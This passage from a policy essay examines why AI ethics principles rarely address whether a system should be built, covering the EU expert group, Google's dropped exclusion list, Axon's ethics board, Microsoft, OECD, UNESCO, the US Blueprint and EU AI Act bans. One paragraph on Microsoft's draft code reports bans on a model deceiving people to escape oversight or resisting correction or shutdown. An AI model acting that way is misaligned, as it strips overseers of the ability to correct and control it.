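According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the group aimed for "consensus in principle" on each chapter at its February 2019 meetings. A toy model shows how easily a consensus rule can remove a clause, though it doesn't describe what happened at those meetings.

Suppose each of 52 members independently objects to a clause with probability *p*, and one objection is enough to remove it. The clause survives only if all 52 accept it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^52. The values of *p* below are invented.

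| Chance that a given member objects | Clause survives with 52 members | Clause survives with 26 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 97% |
| 2% | 35% | 59% |
| 5% | 7% | 26% |

A promise that AI should be fair might belong in the top row, since almost nobody will object to it. A ban on a named use might belong in the bottom row, where each member is 95% likely to accept the ban but the committee still fails to adopt it 93% of the time. A committee can therefore publish a text without bans even though nearly every member would have accepted them.

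In the model, the loss of a clause is also weak evidence of who blocked it. If 26 industry members each have a 5% chance of objecting and 26 other members each have a 1% chance, the clause survives 20% of the time, compared with 77% without the industry members. Industry would have a large effect in that case, but a committee with no industry members would lose the clause about as often if each member had a 5% chance of objecting.

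The group's treatment of the whole list is slightly better evidence. If each member had a 2% chance of objecting to each of the four red lines, and one objection was enough to remove the label, at least one line would keep it in 82% of cases. The group dropped the label from all four, which suggests that members objected to having red lines at all, as Metzinger says they did. But if the chance was 5%, separate objections would remove all four labels in three-quarters of cases, so this evidence is weak.

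Real committees differ from the model in ways that could make a clause more or less likely to survive. Members persuade one another and trade clauses, so their objections are not independent. A lone objector may give in because blocking 51 colleagues is embarrassing, and a threat to resign works only if the others believe it and would mind the resignation. The chair and the officials who draft the text can decide which objections count. The group could also soften a clause instead of deleting it, as it did when it changed "red lines" to "critical concerns" and noted that members disagreed about how serious those concerns were.

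Under the model's rule, one member can get a clause removed, but a member who wants to add a ban needs everyone else to agree. This makes a ban likely to be left out, and that part of the model seems realistic. Metzinger could in principle have refused to sign a text without red lines, but he accepted what he called "a compromise of which I am not proud", while also calling it the best text on the subject in the world.

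### Ethics washing

Metzinger calls the wider problem "ethics washing". In his slides for the European Parliament, he defines it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Others use the term more loosely. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, applies it to commercial actors who co-opt ethicists. Metzinger's definition is harder to test because it depends on what the organisers intended.

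According to Klöver and Fanta, the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. The pause suited companies that wanted no new laws, even if nobody had planned it. Metzinger also recalled companies openly threatening to leave Europe if regulation began.

If the aim was to avoid regulation altogether, it failed, because the EU later passed the AI Act, which bans some uses outright. The European Commission describes the guidelines' seven requirements as guiding its legislative steps. Critics of ethics washing may deserve some credit for the Act, since they argued from the start that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for law. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the values in the April text but called it only a first step.

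Officials can also leave subjects out without a committee. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the paper ignored autonomous weapons completely, and concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They asked whether the arms industry had intervened but offered no evidence. The Commission had its own reasons to avoid the subject, since it wanted investment in AI and had limited powers over defence.

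van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes a dispute over what to do about the problem. Some academics want to replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against treating an attack on ethics washing as an attack on ethics. Van Maanen puts part of the blame on conventional ethics, with its focus on principles, dilemmas and theory. This would help explain why a committee with more philosophers might still write a list of principles. Metzinger's proposed remedies were binding rules and more ethicists at universities, and only the rules would give anyone the power to stop a project.

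### Comparing authors and funders

Telling whether industry authors write differently in general requires looking at more than one committee. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff and colleagues compared 112 documents from 25 countries, checking which of 25 ethical topics each document covered and how deeply. Documents from public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law and regulation, and came from more participatory processes.

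The result gives the authorship explanation limited support, because an author who engages with law is at least thinking about a tool that can prohibit things. But a document can cover all 25 topics and still be written on the assumption that the system will be built. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of commercial interest from that of mandate, because governments write about law partly because they make it.

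Industry might instead shape what academics write by paying for their research. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies promoted the field to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame distinguished between no regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive rules that curb or ban a technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose bans. If so, industry influence would favour texts about fairness and transparency over texts about refusing to build.

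*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argues that funding lets companies look responsible, influence research questions and find sympathetic academics. Metzinger made a related charge in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (Times Higher Education, 2019), and told Forschung & Lehre that philosophers were receiving friendly offers from Huawei and Google.

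One programme shows how hard industry influence is to trace. Amazon co-funded research on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation, an American public funder. According to the article that the Dukakis Institute reposted, Amazon took no part in the peer review of grants, but it could ask researchers for updates and kept a royalty-free right to use resulting intellectual property. The foundation replied that the tools, data and papers would be public. Amazon may not have needed to influence any individual grant, because a programme on fairness already directs researchers towards improving systems. A researcher who wanted to study when to abandon them would have to find other funding.

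None of this work shows that a payment caused a clause to be left out of a set of AI principles, and there are exceptions to the pattern, such as the 2020 conference session on when not to build, which Microsoft researchers helped to organise. Committees without companies also have reasons to bargain. In *The emperor is naked*, Vică, Voinea and Uszkai studied the 2021 meeting where government experts negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and described what they saw as "moral diplomacies" competing for supremacy and political domination.

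Industry probably helped remove the red lines from the EU guidelines, since two members say so and the lobbyist they criticised did not deny it in her published reply. But the June recommendations show that a committee with company members can still recommend a ban. Academics can also get a passage cut, as the dispute over long-term risks shows.

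## Company principles and lists of excluded uses

A company can write its own AI principles without anyone else's consent, and its management can quickly ban a use or drop the ban. Drafting by consensus therefore can't explain what company principles leave out, so they are a good place to look for the effect of commercial incentives.

A company that rules out a use gives up sales, and if it sells general tools, it can't know in advance which ones because it doesn't yet know its customers. Software that sorts photographs may interest a hospital this year and an air force the next. Staff, journalists and campaigners can also quote a published exclusion against the company if it changes its mind. A promise to be fair carries less of this risk, since the company can nearly always argue that it kept the promise.

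Companies also have reasons to refuse some projects. Employees who object can petition or resign, and good AI researchers are expensive to replace. A reputation for refusing some work may reassure customers and regulators, and not building a product avoids liability for it. But these reasons favour a short list of alarming uses that the company can do without. They give it much less reason to adopt a general procedure for turning projects down, because that might later stop a product it wants.

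### Google's four exclusions

Google wrote its list of excluded uses after employees protested against Project Maven, under which it had developed AI for the American military to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports more than 4,000 signatures. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI principles.

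Google called its AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of the seven objectives concern how to build AI, with headings on bias, safety testing, privacy and accountability. A list headed "AI applications we will not pursue" followed, covering four areas in which Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI. Because the promise covers design, it applies before a product exists, which makes it stronger than the Toronto Declaration's advice to consider not deploying.

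| Excluded area | Google's wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful technologies | Those that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"; with a material risk, Google proceeds only if benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Google does the weighing |
| Weapons | Those "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" | Tools with another main purpose that armed forces also use |
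| Surveillance | Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Practices on which countries disagree |
| Unlawful purposes | A purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Systems with a lawful purpose that violate rights as a side effect |

The entry on overall harm can be used to test any project, and it is the only one of the four with much relevance to the city's fraud score. Someone at Google could have used it to reject a system that nobody had thought to list. But the principles did not say who would apply it, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for following them, apart from making them public.

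The ban on weapons may not have covered Project Maven. Software that picks out objects in video injures nobody by itself, and its maker can say that its principal purpose is analysis. But if an officer uses the output to choose a target, the software has arguably facilitated an injury directly. Google also promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. When judging likely uses, it would consider whether a tool was general-purpose or custom-built, a distinction that would matter to a company hoping to sell the same cloud software to everyone.

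Even so, the 2018 text clearly reaches level 2 on the four-level scale. A reader could check a proposed missile guidance system against the text and find that it is plainly excluded.

### The removal of the list

In a later version of its *AI Principles*, Google added that its list of excluded uses "may evolve" as the company's experience deepened. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Bicheno (2025) reported in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* that the section had still been in place a week earlier. Google replaced the old text with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

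James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, gave the reasons in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that companies could now consult frameworks published by the G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. They also pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments with the same values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

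The post does not mention that Google had removed the exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The first two reasons are weak grounds for dropping this list. Google can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, but it didn't need to, because the weapons clause was based on a system's principal purpose. Shared frameworks could replace a company's exclusions if they contained similar ones, but Manyika and Hassabis cite none that does. The argument from competition is stronger. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, refusing to help build it also harms people. Someone with no financial interest in Google could believe this, though it is also an argument for selling to defence ministries.

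Critics focused on Google's broken promise. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC, urged the company to honour its earlier commitments and put preventing harm before profit. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that Google had previously refused to design or deploy technologies whose purpose violated human rights principles, but now promised oversight and "due diligence" to align with those principles and with "user goals". The centre acknowledged that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked it to justify the change and describe its safeguards in detail.

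Bicheno was blunter, writing that Google presumably did not want to miss out on public money for military AI. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The blog post appeared shortly before the company's annual results, as SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out, and a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The new administration had quickly rescinded an order on AI safety practices, so companies were also under less political pressure to keep such promises.

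Google hasn't restored the list, and the version of its *Our AI Principles* online in late August 2026 contains no excluded uses. That version still commits Google to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", now under the heading "Bold innovation". In a report on its AI work, Google (2026) described the principles as "updated last year" and still guiding the company.

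Removing the list takes Google from level 2 to level 1, much as the EU guidelines fell when the expert group deleted its ban on government scoring. Both documents lost specific bans but kept a general ground for refusing to build a system. Under the old list, anyone could have accused Google of breaking its word if it built a weapon. With only the weighing test, Google can answer that it weighed the benefits differently.

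### Axon's advisers

Axon had no list of excluded uses when it set up its AI ethics board in 2018. Instead, it had a board of outsiders to consult, which by the time of the drone dispute had a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police. Greene and colleagues reported that the chief executive, Rick Smith, had made clear that the board had no veto. Members accepted this, and nine of them later wrote in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that they had joined "understanding that we are advisory only".

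For a few years, Axon's ethics board was able to persuade the company not to offer some products at all. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon announced that it would not do so. The company also withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites after the board objected, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*.

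The arrangement failed over a drone armed with a Taser, the electric stun weapon that Axon makes. The Markup (2023) reported that the board spent more than a year on the idea. It considered a narrow version, which police would use only where the drone might save them from firing a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot study. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

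Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was beginning to develop Taser drones for schools. According to Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022), the drones would sit in ceiling modules like smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would launch one remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button. AI-enabled surveillance cameras would provide early warning. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he told the Associated Press that they could save lives and that the public should be discussing them.

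The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Its members had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and before the announcement they pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the twelve resigned, saying in a statement that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem, that far less harmful alternatives existed, and that Axon had bypassed its own commitment to consult them. The first two objections are the kind that Baumer and Silberman's questions would raise about a design.

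On Sunday 5 June, Smith announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project" and called some members' decision to leave unfortunate. The nine published their resignation statement the next day. The vote hadn't stopped the drone, but three days of public outcry and resignations did, at least for a time. Nobody can tell from this sequence how much the resignations added to the outcry. The nine could resign only once, whereas a board with a veto could have used it again on the next proposal. Axon had plainly not given up on drones. The following year, The Markup reported that it had bought a maker of military drones, though these are a different product from a Taser drone in a school ceiling.

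Axon's announcement about body cameras counts as level 2, since it excludes one use in one product line. The ethics board does not raise the level, because management could ignore it.

Axon may have had commercial reasons for taking some advice and not other advice. Stun weapons were its original business, while facial recognition and the social media tool were additions to its range, and a company protecting its business would be expected to give way on the additions first. A simpler explanation, that chief executives dislike abandoning their own ideas, also fits, since Smith had promoted the drone idea since his 2019 book *The End of Killing*.

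### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft relies more on procedure than on a public list. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that the company released in 2022, includes a goal called "fit for purpose", which requires systems to "provide valid solutions for the problems they are designed to solve". Of all the company rules here, this comes closest to asking whether a system should exist, because a system can be fair, private and transparent without solving anything. If the city's fraud score had to meet this goal, the project team would need to show that software trained on old case files detects fraud and doesn't simply pick out people who resemble those caught before.

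Microsoft (2022) decided to carefully analyse every AI system that claims to infer emotional states, using its fit-for-purpose goal to judge validity "upfront". It explained that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and to difficulties in applying such inferences across regions and demographic groups. Without an agreed definition of an emotion, no test can show that a program has detected one, so a strict reviewer could reject the whole product category without considering bias.

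Microsoft's impact assessment template, the form that teams fill in, is less demanding. It tells them to assess "how the system's use will solve the problem", and the word "how" presupposes that the system will solve it. The instruction mentions that there may be several valid solutions, but teams don't have to compare them, so the city's team could fill in this box without considering random checks.

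Under the Standard, teams must also report any system that meets the definition of a "Sensitive Use" to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and follow any additional requirements from the review. A separate category, "Restricted Uses", has its own requirements, and teams must check their systems against both definitions at least once a year.

This has much of what level 3 requires, including a named body and a set occasion for review. But the reporting rule mentions additional requirements, not permission to proceed, so it is hard to call this a go/no-go decision. Level 2 fits better, but only because some restrictions may amount to banning a use.

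Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work of the sensitive-uses team as "hands-on counseling". It also reports that every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, went through oversight and review before deployment. By then Microsoft has already paid to train the model, and the open question is how to release it. Microsoft has since updated the Standard to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

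### A code for the models

Microsoft's newest text, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, governs the conduct of its in-house MAI models. Microsoft AI published it as a draft on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation before revising it to guide development from 2027.

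*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the code's red lines, which neither users nor operators can override. A model may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. It must keep its reasoning visible and stay within the task that operators set. Any AI system it delegates work to must observe limits at least as strict.

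Gibson's account of the draft mentions nothing about whether Microsoft should build a given model. The closest provision is a stated preference for predictable safety and control over "all-purpose superintelligence", with no point at which the company must stop. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), the draft forecasts that superintelligent systems will surpass human performance in most tasks within the next decade. A drafter who expects this will naturally write about control. The bans on helping with cyberattacks and mass harm put the code at level 2, but they limit what a finished model may do. A model must accept being switched off, but Gibson reports no matching duty on the company to halt its development.

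Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), promising that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us". The promise does not include a test for identifying such a system. Frontier developers' capability thresholds are meant to provide one. Two months earlier, Suleyman had ruled out chatbots that produce "simulated erotica". "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said, according to Fortune (2025), adding that other companies would build it.

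### How much commercial incentives explain

Companies often decide against products for reasons of cost, taste or strategy, as Suleyman's remark about erotica illustrates, but their principles mostly lack any commitment about how to decide. Google did its own weighing, Axon could overrule its ethics board, and Microsoft's reviewing office is part of the company. Commercial incentives explain the omission well, because a company that keeps such decisions informal can refuse whatever it likes and still accept the next profitable project.

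They also explain why Google's exclusions appeared when they did. The company had already decided to give up the Maven contract, so the ban on weapons sacrificed little additional business, and it helped to settle an employee revolt. Companies can deal with customers they don't yet know more easily by selling a general tool and restricting what buyers do with it. Microsoft has a code of conduct for business customers of its AI services, and Google pointed to its terms of use when it dropped its list of exclusions.

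An explanation based on incentives is hard to test because it can fit almost anything a company does. It can attribute adopting an exclusion to a wish to calm staff and deleting one to a wish for revenue. Google kept its list for more than six years after the protest, which could mean that the company believed in it or that deleting it would have been embarrassing. Incentives also don't explain why texts from bodies with nothing to sell have the same gap.

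An exclusion is better tested when keeping it becomes expensive and the company is free to drop it quietly. Google's list may have met those conditions by 2025, and Google dropped it. But the government changed and views about national defence sincerely shifted at the same time, so expense may not have been the reason. A supplier that kept its limits on military use when a large customer wanted them removed would be stronger evidence that exclusions can constrain companies.

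## National and intergovernmental principles

Governments and intergovernmental bodies don't depend on selling AI as Google does, yet most of their principles also leave out the question of whether a system should be built. The mandate explanation is that this omission comes from the drafters' mandate, meaning the task and limits they are given when their body is set up or asked for a document. Drafters with a mandate to promote AI, or to guide the people who build it, may have neither the job nor the authority to reject a system.

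This explanation combines two claims. The first is that a body without the power to stop projects will not write about stopping them. The second is that a body writes what its sponsors asked for, whatever its powers. An advisory office charged with protecting people's rights can show which matters more, because it cannot stop projects but its task gives it reason to discuss stopping them. Its principles should at least mention the option of not building a system if the task matters more, and omit it if power does.

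### Principles for encouraging adoption

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, describes its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. OECD ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and leaders of the G20 economies welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. According to the published background to the text, the OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to set up a group of experts to outline principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group had over 50 members, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and met four times. Its task did not include considering which systems should not be trusted or adopted.

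The preamble to the OECD's AI principles describes trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and a possible "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The OECD also wants governments to help trustworthy systems move from research and development to deployment, but it does not describe a route from deployment back to research and development.

The OECD's closest approach to asking whether a system should be built is a safety clause it revised in 2024. Under the clause, people should be able to have a system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This applies to a system that already exists. The OECD's definition of an AI system's life cycle starts with planning and design, but it places the decision to retire a system "during the operation and monitoring phase". A team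 that followed the definition literally would have no set point for dropping a plan. The OECD does recommend managing risk in every phase, including planning, so a careful team could still conclude that it should stop. The text is level 1 on the four-level scale.

China's national principles also grew out of a plan to promote AI. An expert committee under the science ministry issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021, while the ministry was carrying out a 2017 state plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The norms still provide for refusal, so the task of promoting AI does not fully determine what such documents contain. They instruct researchers not to engage in AI research and development that violates ethics, a rule that applies at an earlier stage than the OECD's clause on decommissioning. They also entitle people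 to decline an AI service and to halt a system's operation at any time. But the norms, which are also level 1, leave researchers to review their own work, and the rule on research prohibits no particular purpose, so a researcher who sees no ethical violation can proceed.

In the United States, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set nine principles for federal agencies that design, develop, buy or use AI outside national security and defence. Agencies do have projects to turn down, so if the claim about power is right, their rules should include a way to do it. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), agencies published inventories of their AI systems and began to bring them into compliance with the order "or retire them". Retirement is a stronger consequence than anything in the OECD text, but it again applies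 to systems already in the inventory. The order's main purpose, as its title indicates, is *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*.

The American intelligence agencies' principles fit the claim about power better. According to the Blueprint, they guide personnel on "whether and how to develop and use AI". An agency that builds tools for its own analysts has to settle both questions, but naming them in a set of principles doesn't create a procedure for answering them.

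### UNESCO's test for choosing AI

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has no power to stop an AI project and no particular duty to spread AI. The preamble to its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) cites the agency's constitutional purpose of contributing to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations. UNESCO gave its drafters a broad task. Following a decision by member states, the Director-General formed an expert group in March 2020 to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

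Of these intergovernmental principles, UNESCO's final text most directly addresses whether a system should be built. Under the heading of proportionality, it recommends that people justify both the choice to use AI at all and the method they choose. The method must be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and must not violate human rights. It should also suit the context and have a rigorous scientific foundation.

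The city with the fraud score would find this principle much harder to satisfy than a fairness test. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but the city would have to argue that delaying honest households' rent is proportionate to it. It would also have to defend the scientific basis of software trained on its old case files. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary calls the principle one of "necessity and proportionality", and necessity would require the city to explain why matching payroll records would not be enough. The weakness is that the principle does not assign the decision to anyone else, so the city would judge its own explanation.

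UNESCO also excluded two uses. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the text as saying that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Gabriela Ramos, the agency's lead spokeswoman on the text, said such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. She named no country or company. The exclusion puts the Recommendation at level 2. The quoted sentence covers only use, so a company could build a mass surveillance system and sell it abroad without contradicting it.

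The exclusion also counts against the idea that consensus removes bans. The EU's expert group of 52 dropped its red lines, but an organisation of more than 190 states, including China, kept its bans. They may have survived because they are vague. A government can support a ban on mass surveillance if it expects to argue that its own cameras are not mass surveillance.

### The American Blueprint

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976 to advise the President, and the office cannot order an agency or a company to cancel anything. In 2021 it announced that it would develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world", and it published the Blueprint in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. Its task was to protect people from harmful systems, and refusal appears in the text several times even though the office had no power to impose it.

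The Blueprint's general rule is that the outcomes of testing and risk assessment should include "the possibility of not deploying the system or removing a system from use". This resembles the Toronto Declaration's advice to consider not deploying. Elsewhere the Blueprint goes further and says that systems intended to violate other people's safety, such as technologies designed for stalking, "should not be developed or used". Systems that endanger people unintentionally should not be used until the risk is reduced. Continuous surveillance should not be used in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. These exclusions put the Blueprint at level 2.

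Its technical companion, a handbook for applying the principles, contains advice that may matter more. It recommends that developers compare a system's performance with the existing procedure, including the people who carry it out, and deploy the system only if it outperforms them. Hagendorff had found no detailed treatment of that comparison in any of the 21 guidelines he reviewed. The handbook also recommends that developers consult the public early and reconsider the proposed system in light of the response. Finally, it recommends that they check whether the outcome they are predicting is valid, and not justify using data solely because it has been linked to that outcome in the past. A reviewer who applied this last rule to the city's old fraud files could end the project before anyone trained a model.

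The companion also recommends placing responsibility high enough in an organisation for someone to decide promptly on a rollback. The Blueprint therefore has most of the parts of a go/no-go decision: a comparison, a senior person and the option of not deploying. But it doesn't set a point at which that person must make the decision, and the option of not deploying comes only after testing.

The Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and the office did not intend it to limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including police and intelligence work. It is now in the online archive of the Biden White House, and because it was non-binding, a later administration did not need to repeal it.

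The Blueprint is strong evidence against the claim about power. The office that wrote it had no power to stop any system, yet it discussed stopping them more fully than the OECD did. Its weakness may even have helped, because an agency with a project to protect has less reason to fight over a sentence it can ignore.

### A treaty clause on bans

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention, Council of Europe (2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and binds the states that become parties to it. Article 16 requires governments, which have the power to ban AI uses, to consider "the need for a moratorium or ban", or another suitable measure, for certain uses. The OECD and UNESCO texts impose no comparable legal duty.

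The duty applies only to uses that a government "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government therefore has to assess whether to ban a use only after judging it incompatible, and it may then choose some other measure. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that each party decides for itself what is incompatible. It adds that governments should consider bans only where a use poses an unacceptable risk, that they may first look for ways to reduce the risk, and that they should review any ban so that they can reverse it later. The convention names no excluded use, so it stays at level 1, although the scale was made for principles and fits a treaty poorly.

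The convention also doesn't apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet all its obligations under the convention while a laboratory on its territory developed a system that the government intended to ban.

The mandate explanation works best for the convention's exclusion of national defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 had already put defence outside the organisation's remit, so the exclusion can be explained without arms industry influence. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that readers have to understand the treaty as a product of negotiation within this organisation, which affected how it covers public authorities and private companies.

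### What EU law forbids

Legislators can forbid AI practices, as the EU did in Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act. The article originally prohibited eight practices, and these bans began to apply in February 2025. A 2026 amendment added two more. Most of the bans cover three acts: "placing on the market", which means supplying a system in the EU for the first time; "putting into service", which means supplying it to a customer for first use or starting to use one's own; and use. In the table, "supply" refers to the first two.

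| Prohibited practice | Acts covered | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people through hidden or deceptive techniques | Supply and use | Applies only if it distorts behaviour and significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Supply and use | Same condition |
| Social scoring | Supply and use | Applies only if people suffer in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to their behaviour |
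| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Supply and use | Applies only to predictions made solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Creating facial recognition databases from scraped images | Supply and use | Applies only to untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Supply and use | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Supply and use | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data stays legal |
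| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Use only | Exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing grave threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
| Making intimate or sexual material of real people without consent | Supply and use | Safeguards can make a general-purpose tool legal |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Supply and use | Same, with some defences under national law |

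None of the ten bans forbids building a system as such. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company may therefore build a social scoring system, but it may not sell the system in the EU or start using it there. The ban on live biometric identification by police covers only its use, so companies may also sell systems for that purpose.

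In practice a ban on supply and use discourages building, because few companies will pay to develop a product they can't sell or use. The effect is weaker for a company with customers outside the EU. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But a Paris developer that sells only outside the EU can avoid the ban on supply. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies continue to export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

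The EU's legal powers help explain why its bans begin when a system reaches the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, cites Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty as its legal basis. The original Act also cited Article 114, alongside an article on data protection. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works. A legislature acting under that power will naturally regulate products when someone offers them for sale or puts them to use, and has a weaker claim to regulate what stays in a laboratory. The EU can still ask whether a system should exist, but its mandate moves that question to a later stage.

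It is unclear whether the Act bans the city's fraud score. Benefit fraud is a crime, so a score based only on an applicant's age, neighbourhood and similar traits might fall under the ban on predicting crime. If the city added a mismatch between declared income and payroll records, the score would have a factual basis, and the city would have a good argument that the ban no longer applied. The software would then probably count as "high-risk", a category for which the Act sets rules on how to build a system, including risk management, good data and human oversight. The same 2026 amendment postponed these obligations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

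### The ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. In 2022, the American Blueprint listed these apps as an example of unsafe technology, noting that they had spread at an alarming rate and that the abuse disproportionately affected women. The EU prohibited them in the 2026 amendment, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

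*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which treat suppliers and users differently. A supplier breaks the law if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the law if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design, getting them requires little or no modification of the system, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. Large companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

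The law therefore addresses whether one kind of product should be built at all, but only how another should be built. An app designed to undress people is illegal in the EU unless it secures the explicit consent of everyone depicted, however well it is engineered. A general image generator that could produce the same pictures may stay on sale if its maker adds adequate protection. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. This division seems sensible, because banning every tool capable of making such an image would remove most image generators from the market. It also shows that legislators usually ban a product outright only when its purpose is very narrow.

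EDRi agreed that the harms the ban was meant to address were real but objected that legislators had rushed it. The Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions, and EDRi thought the EU should have used it instead of adding new bans through a law on simplification. The complaint is reasonable, but the ban also shows that the list can grow when a particular harm attracts enough attention. A company such as Google can delete its own list in an afternoon, while the EU would need another legislative process to remove a ban.

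### The Manchester Compact

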